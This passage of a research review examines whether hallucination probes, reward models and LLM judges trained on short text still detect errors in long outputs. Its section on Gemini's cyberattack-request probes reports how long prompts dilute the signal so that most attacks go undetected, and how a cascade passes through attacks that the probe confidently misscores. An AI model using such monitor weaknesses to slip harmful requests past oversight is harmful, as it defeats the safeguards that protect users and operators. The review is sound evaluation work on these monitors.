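A gap of 0.10 in AUC between short-trained and long-trained probes is large here. The paper's main linear probe for this model, trained on a mixture of mostly long answers, reached an AUC of 0.85 on LongFact. If the long-trained probes in this test did about as well, the short-trained ones reached about 0.75. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.76 and needs no training or labels. Training a probe on trivia and running it on long answers may therefore have gained a developer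 little over using perplexity.

The probes scored each entity separately, and the researchers computed AUC over entities, not whole answers. The gap therefore can't be explained by false alarms accumulating as an output gets longer. The probes trained on short text were worse at judging individual entities in long text.

Obeso and colleagues ran this test only with linear probes. They expected the same pattern from their stronger LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probes, which also train small add-on weights inside the language model, because they thought the gap came from the data and not from the probe's capacity.

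Even when trained on long text, the LoRA probes caught only about 70% of fabricated entities in LongFact answers at a 10% false positive rate, compared with over 90% in trivia answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. On short factual questions, they also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%, but cut the share it attempted from 76% to 19%, so it gave fewer than half as many correct answers. The same rule would stop long answers more often, because one false alarm among hundreds of entities is enough to trigger it.

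### What else differed besides length

Some of the detectors in the study had no training data at all, so they show how much harder the long test was for reasons other than training. These are the AUC scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | Training data | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.91 | 0.72 |
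| Linear probe | Mostly long | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LoRA probe | Mostly long | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Token entropy measures how many different next words the model considered plausible. Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled continuations differ in meaning. All three untrained methods scored 0.14 to 0.20 lower on long answers, so long answers may be harder to check, or these trivia answers may be unusually easy. The second explanation has some support, because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, which removes borderline cases.

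Obeso and colleagues also tried asking the model whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the model for this task barely helped, even when the training examples came from long answers. A shortage of long examples therefore doesn't seem to have been the problem for this detector, although they note that a different prompt or training set might have worked better.

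None of this explains why probes trained on short text and probes trained on long text perform differently on the same long answers. Length is the most obvious possible cause, but the two training sets also differed in topic, labeling method, and number of labels per example.

The change of topic probably isn't the main cause. The mixed-length linear probe scored 0.86 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions it hadn't trained on, about the same as on LongFact. So changing the subject didn't noticeably lower the score when the answers stayed long and the labelling system stayed the same. The change was only moderate, though, because some of the training questions were about medicine.

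A more serious worry is that the labels on the long test answers came from the same Claude system as the labels on the long training answers, while the trivia labels came from comparing answers with a known solution. The long-trained probe could have learned the system's habits, such as marking obscure but true details as fabricated, while the short-trained probe could not. If 16% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, in line with the 84% human agreement, even a perfect detector would score an AUC of only 0.84. The LoRA probes scored about 0.89 and 0.90 on LongFact, so either the labels are better than the sample of 50 suggests or the probes had learned some of the labeller's mistakes.

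There is also evidence against this explanation. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabelled 224 of the test answers, the probes' AUC rose by about 0.01. If the probes had mostly been copying Sonnet's mistakes, their AUC should have fallen, unless the two Claude models make the same mistakes. The LoRA probe also reached an AUC of 0.88 at telling right from wrong answers to maths problems, where the labels depended on the final answer and no entities were involved.

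The long-trained probe's advantage may still come from having more labels, because Obeso and colleagues matched the training sets by number of answers, and each long answer carries many labels. This could also explain why the gap stayed steady as the short-trained probe improved. If AUC rises by a similar amount each time the number of labels doubles, a probe that always has, say, thirty times as many labels will stay ahead by a constant margin. A cleaner experiment would put the same facts into one-line and long answers, label both with one system, and match the number of labelled entities.

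Either way, developers have a fairly clear reason to train on long labelled answers, which worked better and may be less expensive than they look. With LoRA, probes for three other models reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact after training on only 2,000 long answers each. Labels can also be reused across models, since a probe for Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as on Mistral's own. Obeso and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing long and short examples, though training on long ones alone also worked well.

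### Probes on million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests a much larger jump in length. Its probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence is by analogy, because the probes look for harmful requests in prompts rather than errors in a model's outputs. But the experiment controls length more tightly than the trivia test does, because the team built the long prompts by surrounding short requests, harmful or harmless, with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, while the short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000.

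The main training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. It contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The team trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data.

The simplest probe scored every token and averaged the scores. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The dilution described in the previous section predicts this failure on long attacks.

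An attention probe is supposed to avoid this by giving more weight to tokens that matter. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network to get a vector **y**ⱼ. Each "head" of the probe then computes

Σⱼ exp(**q** · **y**ⱼ)(**v** · **y**ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(**q** · **y**ⱼ)

where **q** and **v** come from training. The product **v** · **y**ⱼ is the evidence from token j, and exp(**q** · **y**ⱼ) is its weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights, an operation called softmax, makes the result a weighted average. The probe adds up the results from all its heads.

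An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their main results this probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts. Dilution, which they mention when explaining their alternative to softmax, fits the numbers better: the attack's share of the total weight shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Suppose an attack takes up 20 tokens and each gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack then has 91% of the total weight in a 2,000-token prompt, but only about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

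The probes may have missed some attacks because their thresholds were too high for long prompts. The team chose each probe's threshold using only shorter prompts. The probes might still have scored long attacks higher than harmless long prompts, with both scores below the threshold. If so, a lower threshold would have caught many of the attacks. We can't tell from the miss rates alone whether this happened or the probes really lost the signal.

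An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of long attacks, but the same kind of probe trained on long prompts as well missed only 1.3%. Because the type of text was also the same, this is close to an ideal test of the claim that short training data causes the failure. However, the long prompts contained only one thing to find, so the result doesn't show how probes handle text with more parts to check.

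### Maxima and rolling windows

Kramár and colleagues also looked for designs that could handle long prompts without training on them. Their MultiMax probe replaces each head's weighted average with the single highest value:

Σₕ maxⱼ (**v**ₕ · **y**ⱼ)

As expected for a maximum, MultiMax avoided dilution but raised more false alarms on long prompts. It missed 0.4% of long attacks, while its false positive rate rose from 0.3% on short harmless prompts to 7.8% on long ones. This increase is smaller than it would be if false alarms were independent. Even if the short prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens, independent false alarms would occur on about 24% of prompts 90 times as long.

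Their other design uses a rolling window. The probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. A single odd token is less likely to cause a false flag because its neighbours lower the average, while a harmful sentence usually fills a whole window and keeps the average high. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

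| Detector | Trained on long prompts? | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | No | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (softmax) | No | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention (softmax) | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | No | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling window | No | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | No probe training | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
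| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | No probe training | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Training on short text was therefore harmful in combination with a particular aggregation rule. With a different rule, a probe that had never seen a long prompt did almost as well as one trained on them. But results depended heavily on the details of the probe's design. A probe trained with softmax and switched to the maximum only afterwards flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, and a version of MultiMax with twenty heads flagged 82%.

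The team also compared designs on a weighted error rate across all their test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The rolling-window probe scored 2.6% and the mean probe 6.2%, while the attention probe scored 3.5% when trained on short text and 2.4% when trained on long text. The rolling-window probe beat the short-trained attention probe in more than 99% of resamples of the training seeds, but many of these results have wide error bars. On public datasets where the training and test text were alike, ordinary attention probes did as well as any other design, so the new rules help only when the text changes in length between training and testing.

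Another successful probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it found designs that also rely on maxima. Kramár and colleagues describe the probe as trained only on short prompts. This is true of its weights, but according to an appendix, the scores that guided the search included errors on long prompts. The probe is therefore weaker evidence than the rolling-window result that training on short text transfers to long text.

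Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and the expense was for computing rather than labelling. A probe trains on the activations of every token, and the activations for a set of million-token prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. The answers in Obeso and colleagues' study had at most 2,048 tokens, too few for this to be a serious problem, and the study's main expense was checking facts.

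The Gemini models in the table were prompted with written instructions and had no probe training. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. So a detector can fail on long text even if it wasn't trained on short examples of the task, and a more capable detector of the same kind may not have this problem.

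Probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than these models, and the team combined the two in a cascade. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and otherwise passes the prompt to Gemini. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, although the error bars overlap. A similar cascade could work for error detection. However, an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the larger model, so a probe that misses 88% of long attacks would make a poor first stage.

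The work has informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. But a planted request is easier to detect than an error, because a request for malware stands out in the middle of someone's code, while a wrong date in a report looks like any other date.

### When the definition of correct changes

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) supports the worry about labels in the trivia experiment. In it, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, to predict how correct a whole output was. Each probe had 1,800 training examples. Three of the test sets had short answers, including TriviaQA, and three had longer outputs: answers to biomedical questions and two sets of news summaries.

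Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. They discard outputs, starting with the most suspicious, and track the average correctness of the rest. A score of 1 means the order is as good as possible, and 0 means it's no better than random.

The most robust probe tested was a simple neural network that takes the average activations from a middle layer of the model as input. On Llama, it scored 0.63 on the short test sets and 0.32 on the long ones when its training data came from the same dataset as the test data. When the training mixture left out the dataset used for testing, it scored 0.46 on the short sets and 0.03 on the long ones. The long outputs were therefore harder even with matching training data, and the probe barely worked on long datasets missing from its training data.

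The design can't show that the change from short to long text caused this result because, as Stacey and colleagues warn, their shifts mix changes in length, subject, task and difficulty. Training on a single dataset from the same task gave an average of only 0.07 on the long sets. For the news summaries, a probe trained on one collection of summaries did badly on another, so a shortage of summaries in the training data can't explain the result.

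Their finding about labels is more useful. The main results use AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an output is consistent with a reference answer. They also trained probes on verdicts from a language model acting as a judge, then tested them against AlignScore. On short answers, these probes scored nearly as well as probes trained on AlignScore (0.66 compared with 0.69). On long answers, the score fell from 0.39 to −0.08. The training and test answers came from the same dataset, so changing the labelling method was enough to eliminate the probe's performance without any change in length.

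The long answers in this comparison all come from one dataset of biomedical questions, so the size of the effect may be unusual. The comparison still shows how disagreement over labels could cause a gap like the one between trivia and LongFact. Two graders mostly agree on whether "Paris" is the right answer to a trivia question, but they can easily disagree about a paragraph with one mistake because they have to decide how much the mistake matters. Labelling each entity separately, as Obeso and colleagues did, avoids some of this disagreement.

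How well probes seemed to transfer also depended heavily on the grader. When Stacey and colleagues graded the long outputs with the language-model judge instead of AlignScore, the main probe's score on left-out datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14. Transfer looked better still when they also used the judge's verdicts for training.

Stacey and colleagues also found that probes on middle layers scored higher on unfamiliar data than probes on the final layer, with averages of 0.27 and 0.06, although the two differed little on familiar data. Obeso and colleagues attached their probes about 95% of the way through the model, so their probe trained on short text might have transferred better from a middle layer. However, the benefit that Stacey and colleagues measured was mostly on short answers, so a middle layer might not have helped much on long ones.

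One of their remedies worked only on short text. When an answer looked unlike the training data, they relied less on the probe and more on the probability that the model had assigned to its answer. This recovered most of the lost performance on the short sets, but left scores near zero on the long sets, where the model's probability was no better than chance. Like the product of step scores discussed earlier, the probability of an entire answer tends to fall with every added token, so it's a poor guide to whether a long answer is right.

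### A probe that names the error

In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a detector called the Latent Critic, which reads activations and writes a short verdict, whereas a linear probe returns a number. It checks tool calls, which are structured commands that an AI agent sends to other software, for values that the user never supplied. If a user says "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent books a flight for 26 March, the date is ungrounded even if it suits the user. The detector would output "ungrounded: date".

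The detector is a LoRA adapter that runs alongside the agent's language model, which stays unchanged. Once the tool call is complete, a special token prompts the adapter to write its verdict. The training data came from conversations with a simulated user who withheld some details. The simulated user kept a hidden list of which details had come up, so the correct label for each value was known automatically. A person checked the labels in the test sets.

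With Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the Latent Critic reached an AUC of 0.97 on familiar kinds of task and 0.93 on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe on the unmodified model scored 0.78 and 0.62. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a linear probe on the activations altered by their adapter, it scored 0.94 and 0.92. The adapter had apparently changed the activations in a way that let a linear probe transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

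This gives a weak reason to doubt the assumption that LoRA probes would show the same short-to-long gap as linear ones. It is weak because the improvement didn't hold up on a second model. With Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the Latent Critic's AUC dropped from 0.93 to 0.65 on unfamiliar tasks, almost the same as the 0.63 that a separate judge model scored by reading the text.

On familiar tasks with Qwen, the Latent Critic identified the right parameter more than 80% of the time. The agent recovered from its mistakes in 37% of cases when the message named the invented parameter, and in 24% when a generic message said the call was blocked. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Latent Critic caught only 39% of ungrounded calls, compared with 4% for the linear probe.

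The paper provides little evidence about long outputs. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested robustness with values ranging from a single token to a few sentences, and even the longest would be a small fraction of a LongFact answer. A tool call also names each of its parts, so the detector doesn't have to find where each claim begins and ends. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe locating errors in open-ended text as an unsolved problem.

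The timing experiment suggests why tool calls are a favourable case. Before the agent wrote the call, the detector's average probability for "ungrounded" was 20%. It jumped to 95% as soon as the agent wrote the name of the parameter whose value it was about to invent. An error with such a definite location should be about as easy to find in a longer call, provided the activations still carry the signal. They sometimes didn't when a user gave a time but no date and the agent invented the date, because the real time could mask the invented date. The signal also broke down when the model got stuck in a loop and kept generating, though this may have more to do with the looping than with the length.

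## Experiments with reward models and errors planted in long responses

A reward model usually only has to pick the best of several responses, so researchers can test one on long text without labelling every claim. The most direct tests come from Long-form RewardBench, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026. They measured accuracy on ordinary long responses, planted errors at chosen positions in responses of chosen lengths, and trained reward models on examples of different lengths. Generative reward models benefited from longer training examples, and the one they tested on planted errors did worse as responses got longer. Length affected classifiers much less in both experiments.

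### Ordinary long responses

The benchmark has five tasks: open-ended questions from Quora, questions to answer from retrieved documents, chat requests, writing assignments, and maths problems from DeltaBench, a benchmark of errors in long reasoning. More than 15 language models wrote the responses, and the team discarded any shorter than 200 tokens.

The team could verify the maths answers automatically, but language models labelled the other four tasks. GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each question and scored the responses against them. The team then picked one response at random as the "chosen" one, along with three that scored lower. They kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the chosen response clearly better than each of the others. A reward model gets credit only if it ranks the chosen response above all three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Each maths question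 pairs one correct response with one incorrect one, so the chance rate is 50%.

Huang and colleagues tested over 20 reward models, and the best scored about 75%. They later used the last two models in this table in the planted-error test.

| Reward model | Type | Long-form RewardBench | Maths questions only | RewardBench 2 (short responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3B) | Classifier | 74.9% | 78.7% | 74.9% |
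| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6% | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4% | 80.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6% | 90.2% | 77.2% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (8B) | Classifier | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9% | 73.1% | 64.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do significantly worse on long responses than on general text, but the scores by themselves are weak evidence that long responses are harder to judge. The conclusion holds against the original RewardBench, where many of these models score around 90%, but each question there has only two responses, so guessing gets 50%. RewardBench 2 is a fairer comparison because most of its questions have four responses. Its responses average 312 tokens, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The 22 models in Huang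 and colleagues' main results average 71.8% on RewardBench 2 and 70.2% on the long benchmark. These models were all top performers on long responses, which probably raises their average on the long benchmark a little, and the two benchmarks ask different questions.

The labels are also questionable. Chen and colleagues object that using language models to label a test of language-model judges is potentially circular. The labels seem to depend on how someone asks for a judgement. GPT-4o supplied the criteria and scores behind them, but when it had to pick the best of four responses to a Quora question, it agreed with the final label only 46.5% of the time. Because the chosen responses came largely from commercial models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, a reward model could get some items right just by recognising a stronger model's style.

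Generative models did much worse when they had to score each response separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 73.6% to 40.8%, and GPT-4o from 60.9% to 41.1%. They often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as a mistake. The drop matters for anyone checking a single report, because there may be no alternative version to compare it with.

### One error in up to 8,000 tokens

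The planted-error test avoids most of the labelling problems, because the researchers know what is wrong and where. They excluded maths, because inserting an error into a derivation would disrupt the steps after it, and took 100 instructions from the other four tasks. For each instruction, Gemini 2.5 wrote eight responses of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. If a response was too short, the team had it extended.

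They then made two copies of each response. They inserted a false statement, which GPT-4o had written to fit the surrounding text, into one copy and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other. A second version of the test used a harmful phrase and a harmless counterpart instead. The reward model has to score the copy with the true or harmless text higher, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

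The number of insertion points grows with length, at one per thousand tokens, but the reported total of 7,200 pairs implies that each pair contains only one error. The shortest response has one insertion point, the next has two, and so on up to eight, which makes 36 combinations of length and position. Multiplying 36 by 100 instructions and 2 kinds of error gives 7,200. Putting all the errors into one copy would have produced only 1,600 pairs, and the longest responses would have been easier to reject because they contained eight errors each.

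GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as responses got longer. It did worst on errors in the middle of a response. The Skywork classifier was much less affected by length, but it was more accurate when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues describe these patterns in the text without giving accuracies.

The classifier's result is limited evidence that it can flag errors in a single long response, because the two copies it compared differ in only one statement. Even a detector that averages its part scores would rank two such copies of a 100-part output correctly, because all the other scores cancel out. With only one copy, it would have great difficulty telling the diluted error from noise. A classifier could therefore do equally well on pairs of every length and still be unable to flag an 8,000-token response without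 a second copy for comparison.

GPT-4o may also have had a harder task than the classifier, which scores one copy at a time. If GPT-4o chose between the copies, as it did in the main benchmark, it had to read both, up to 16,000 tokens in total. Some of its decline might then come from the difficulty of comparing two long texts. GPT-4o was also the weakest of the 22 models in the main results, so its decline is weak evidence about generative models in general.

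Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier did better near the end because it had learned to give more weight to later text, since the two inputs in a preference pair begin with the same instruction and differ only afterwards. A simpler explanation is that many classifier reward models compute their score from the activations at the last token, and an error near the end is closer to that token. Training a classifier on pairs that differ only near the start of the response would help to separate these explanations.

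### Training on responses of different lengths

Neither result so far shows whether short training examples cause the problem. To find out, Huang and colleagues built a training set of 30,000 preference pairs. They generated the instructions by back-translation, in which a language model reads an existing text and writes an instruction that the text could answer. They produced and labelled the responses as they had for the benchmark. They sorted the responses into four groups by length, fine-tuned classifiers and generative reward models on each group, and tested them all on Long-form RewardBench.

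The classifiers scored about the same whichever group they trained on. The generative models tended to score higher after training on longer responses, though Huang and colleagues again don't give the size of the difference in the text. They conclude that classifiers can handle longer text without specific training on it, while generative models are sensitive to the length of the responses they train on. The generative models' scores also depended heavily on the underlying language model, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama.

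This experiment controls the number of labels better than the one with probes, where each long answer had many labels and each trivia answer had one. Here each preference pair has one label, which marks the better response, however long the responses are. The same system also labelled the training and test data. The four groups could still differ in subject, because some kinds of request lead to longer responses.

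The choice of test matters more, because Huang and colleagues ran the retrained models on the main benchmark, where the chosen response is usually better overall, and not on the pairs with planted errors. A classifier trained on short pairs might have learned GPT-4o's general writing preferences, which would transfer to long responses, without learning to find mistakes. This result and the probe results in the previous section can both be right, because the probes, which lost accuracy after training on short text, had to judge individual names and dates.

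The generative models could have lost points for failing to follow the answer format, even if they judged no worse. Huang and colleagues tested three existing generative reward models that had been fine-tuned as judges, and all three often failed to return a valid answer. Skywork-Critic, which was designed to choose among responses, failed to do so on 69% of the best-of-four questions. The researchers think that most such models are overfitted to choosing between two responses. A model fine-tuned on short inputs might similarly fail to follow the answer format on long ones, and the benchmark would count that as a wrong judgement.

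### The general weakness on long inputs

Language models often do worse on long inputs, even in tasks other than finding errors. The best-known example is the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which a model misses information in the middle of its input that it would use at either end. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual test design. The researchers give a model a question and 20 documents, change the position of the document that contains the answer, and measure how accuracy changes.

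GPT-4o's results with planted errors closely resemble this effect, as Huang and colleagues note. The match is less exact if GPT-4o read both copies in one prompt. The end of the first copy and the start of the second would then be near the middle of the input, where the effect predicts low accuracy, but GPT-4o did relatively well on errors at either end of a response. Perhaps models attend more to the start and end of each document.

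*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. Performance improved when the models recited the evidence before solving the problem. A critic that quotes a passage before commenting on it, as CriticGPT does, might get some of the same benefit, but it has to find the suspicious passage first.

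Newer models still have the problem to varying degrees. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, on school maths problems hidden in filler text. With 8,000 tokens of input, one Qwen model solved only 4% of problems placed in the middle, and repeating the problem there didn't help. Putting a second copy at the end instead brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their usual accuracy for problems at the end. With 64,000 tokens, this worked fully for two of the four models examined and left the other two 10 to 12 points short. Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

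Models don't always do worst in the middle, however. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in several languages, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs. But most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence, which the researchers attribute to shallow cues such as repeated words rather than good understanding of that part.

If long inputs were the main difficulty for judges, we'd expect accuracy to fall with length on most kinds of text. Chen and colleagues tested this on LongJudgeBench, a collection of six datasets with labels from human experts and outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. They divided the outputs in each dataset into quarters by length and ran four strong recent models as judges: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

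Accuracy generally declined with length on three datasets: one of research reports, one of scientific surveys and one of long chains of reasoning. On another set of research reports, all four judges were most accurate on the second-shortest quarter of outputs. On creative writing, some judges did better on longer pieces, and medical reviews showed no consistent pattern. These mixed results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that accuracy falls as outputs get longer. Even the three declines don't isolate the effect of length, because longer outputs within a dataset may also differ in quality or subject.

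Average accuracy across all judges and settings was 56%. It would be higher if every question had only two options, but the judge had to call a tie when experts rated two outputs equal. Refusals and inputs too long for the model counted as wrong.

General weakness on long inputs could also explain the training-length result. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model, as its developers trained it further on long text. Early on, the model had particular trouble with information 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but this weakness shrank substantially as training continued. So a generative reward model that improves after training on long preference pairs may have become better at reading long text without learning anything new about errors.

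One could test this by training a model on unlabelled long documents and then on short labelled pairs. If it matched a model trained on long labelled pairs, the short labels weren't limiting its performance. Developers would then save a good deal of money, because unlabelled long documents are cheaper than careful labels for long responses.

None of this explains why Skywork's classifier coped with long responses in the planted-error test. It is built on an ordinary Llama model, which presumably has the usual trouble with long inputs. The cancellation between two near-identical copies may partly explain its success.

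### The bias towards longer answers

Many reward models also score longer responses higher regardless of quality. People who compare responses tend to prefer longer ones, so long responses are overrepresented among the preferred responses in preference datasets (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). A reward model trained on such data can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score for a standard reward model, and the most successful correction reduced it only to 0.47. Process reward models have the same bias, and *CoLD* (2025) tries to remove it with a penalty for long steps and a small learned module that detects padding.

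Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length could outweigh correctness in reward models' scores. For each school maths problem, they generated a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a longer correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. None of the five reward models they tested did. An older one did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but often picked the correct solution when it was much longer. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

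Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They subtracted the average activations for short correct solutions from those for long ones to get a direction that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. For the older model, the correlation between length and reward on general text dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. The correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8% when each of the five models picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem.

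*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two other corrections, balancing the lengths in the training data and separating length from quality inside the model. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer. A long report often deserves a higher score because it covers more.

Length bias can't explain the planted-error results, because the two copies in each pair are almost the same length. But it may have affected the main benchmark. On the four tasks that language models labelled, the chosen responses were on average 33% to 55% longer than the rejected ones. On the maths questions they were only 5% longer, and most classifiers did relatively badly there, scoring around 70% when choosing between two responses. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the classifiers' inability to work through a problem before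 answering, which is probably a large part of the explanation.

The bias could also explain why training length didn't matter for the classifiers. If a classifier learned from short pairs that the more detailed response usually wins, it would still do fairly well on long pairs where the more detailed response also tends to win. Testing the retrained classifiers on the planted-error pairs would show whether they had learned anything beyond this preference for detail.

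Length can also mislead stronger judges. Chen and colleagues describe a question about how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of general software instructions, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. That omission would have been obvious in a one-paragraph answer, but Qwen3-Max gave the response 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

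### Reward models trained for long inputs

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, trained reward models to handle up to 128,000 tokens. In their tests, the extra length is in the background material that a response has to be consistent with, and the responses come from ordinary tasks such as summarising or answering questions. LongRM is therefore closer to OpenAI's 2022 summary critics, with their longer source passages, than to a system for checking long reports.

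Their training has two stages. In the first, the reward model trains on a mix of long examples and ordinary short ones. To label a long example, they pick out the passages that matter and have a strong model judge the responses using only those. They keep that judgment as the label and add the discarded text back until the example reaches the desired length. The second stage trains the reward model to prefer explanations that agree with the verdicts they accompany, because untrained models often gave explanations that favored one response and then picked the other.

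The table gives accuracy on choices between two responses. The columns for 4,000 to 128,000 tokens refer to the length of the input.

| Reward model | 4,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | RewardBench (short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% | 84.4% |
| Con-J after both stages | 65.4% | 48.2% | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 60.3% | 53.3% | 87.0% | 78.1% |
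| Selene-Mini (8B) | 58.0% | 56.0% | 57.0% | 82.1% |
| Selene-Mini after both stages | 64.1% | 58.4% | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no added training | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% | 84.1% |

The gains at 128,000 tokens are huge, but much of the improvement can't be better judgement. Before training on long examples, Con-J scored 0.8%, while guessing would score 50%, so it must have almost never returned a usable verdict. The training taught it to return one. Tang and colleagues report that models often failed to follow the required format on long inputs. At 32,000 tokens, if Con-J's valid answers were at least as accurate as guesses, about two thirds or more of its outputs were invalid.

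Qwen2.5-72B scored higher at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000 without any of this training, so the longest questions are probably easier in some other way. Selene-Mini's reward-model training had included no long examples, yet its accuracy barely changed with length. That accuracy was close to chance throughout, so it had little room to fall, but the result does show that training on short examples needn't lead to a collapse when the underlying language model can handle long inputs. Selene-Mini's later rise from 57% to 82% at 128,000 tokens is better evidence than Con-J's rise that the training improved judgement.

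Two classifiers that received similar training gained only about 2 points. Tang and colleagues think the classifiers were already accurate and the training set was too small for them. A classifier also returns a number whatever the input, so it can't answer in an invalid format. That would explain why long training examples helped generative models much more than classifiers in both this study and Huang and colleagues'. Neither study reports how much the generative models improved when invalid answers are excluded, and Tang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of short data.

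Other work applies short-text judges to longer material. *S2L-RM* uses existing short-input reward models on tasks with long inputs. A separate checker first keeps only the responses that are factually close enough to a trusted reference, and the reward model then scores them without seeing the long document. This requires a reliable reference, which a developer may not have for the outputs that most need checking. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduces PrefBERT, a scoring model trained on responses of several sentences to a paragraph, and reports that it remains reliable on varied long passages. This is mildly encouraging for short-to-long transfer, but PrefBERT was trained on ratings of overall quality rather than labeled errors.

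Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenReward* that reward models struggle with long, knowledge-heavy responses because judging them requires facts that the models don't have. They therefore train a reward model to call outside tools for evidence. One of Chen and colleagues' results fits this explanation. When judges had to decide whether a long chain of reasoning ended in the right answer, they were correct 55% of the time on their own and 82% of the time with a reference answer.

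## Benchmarks of errors in long chains of reasoning

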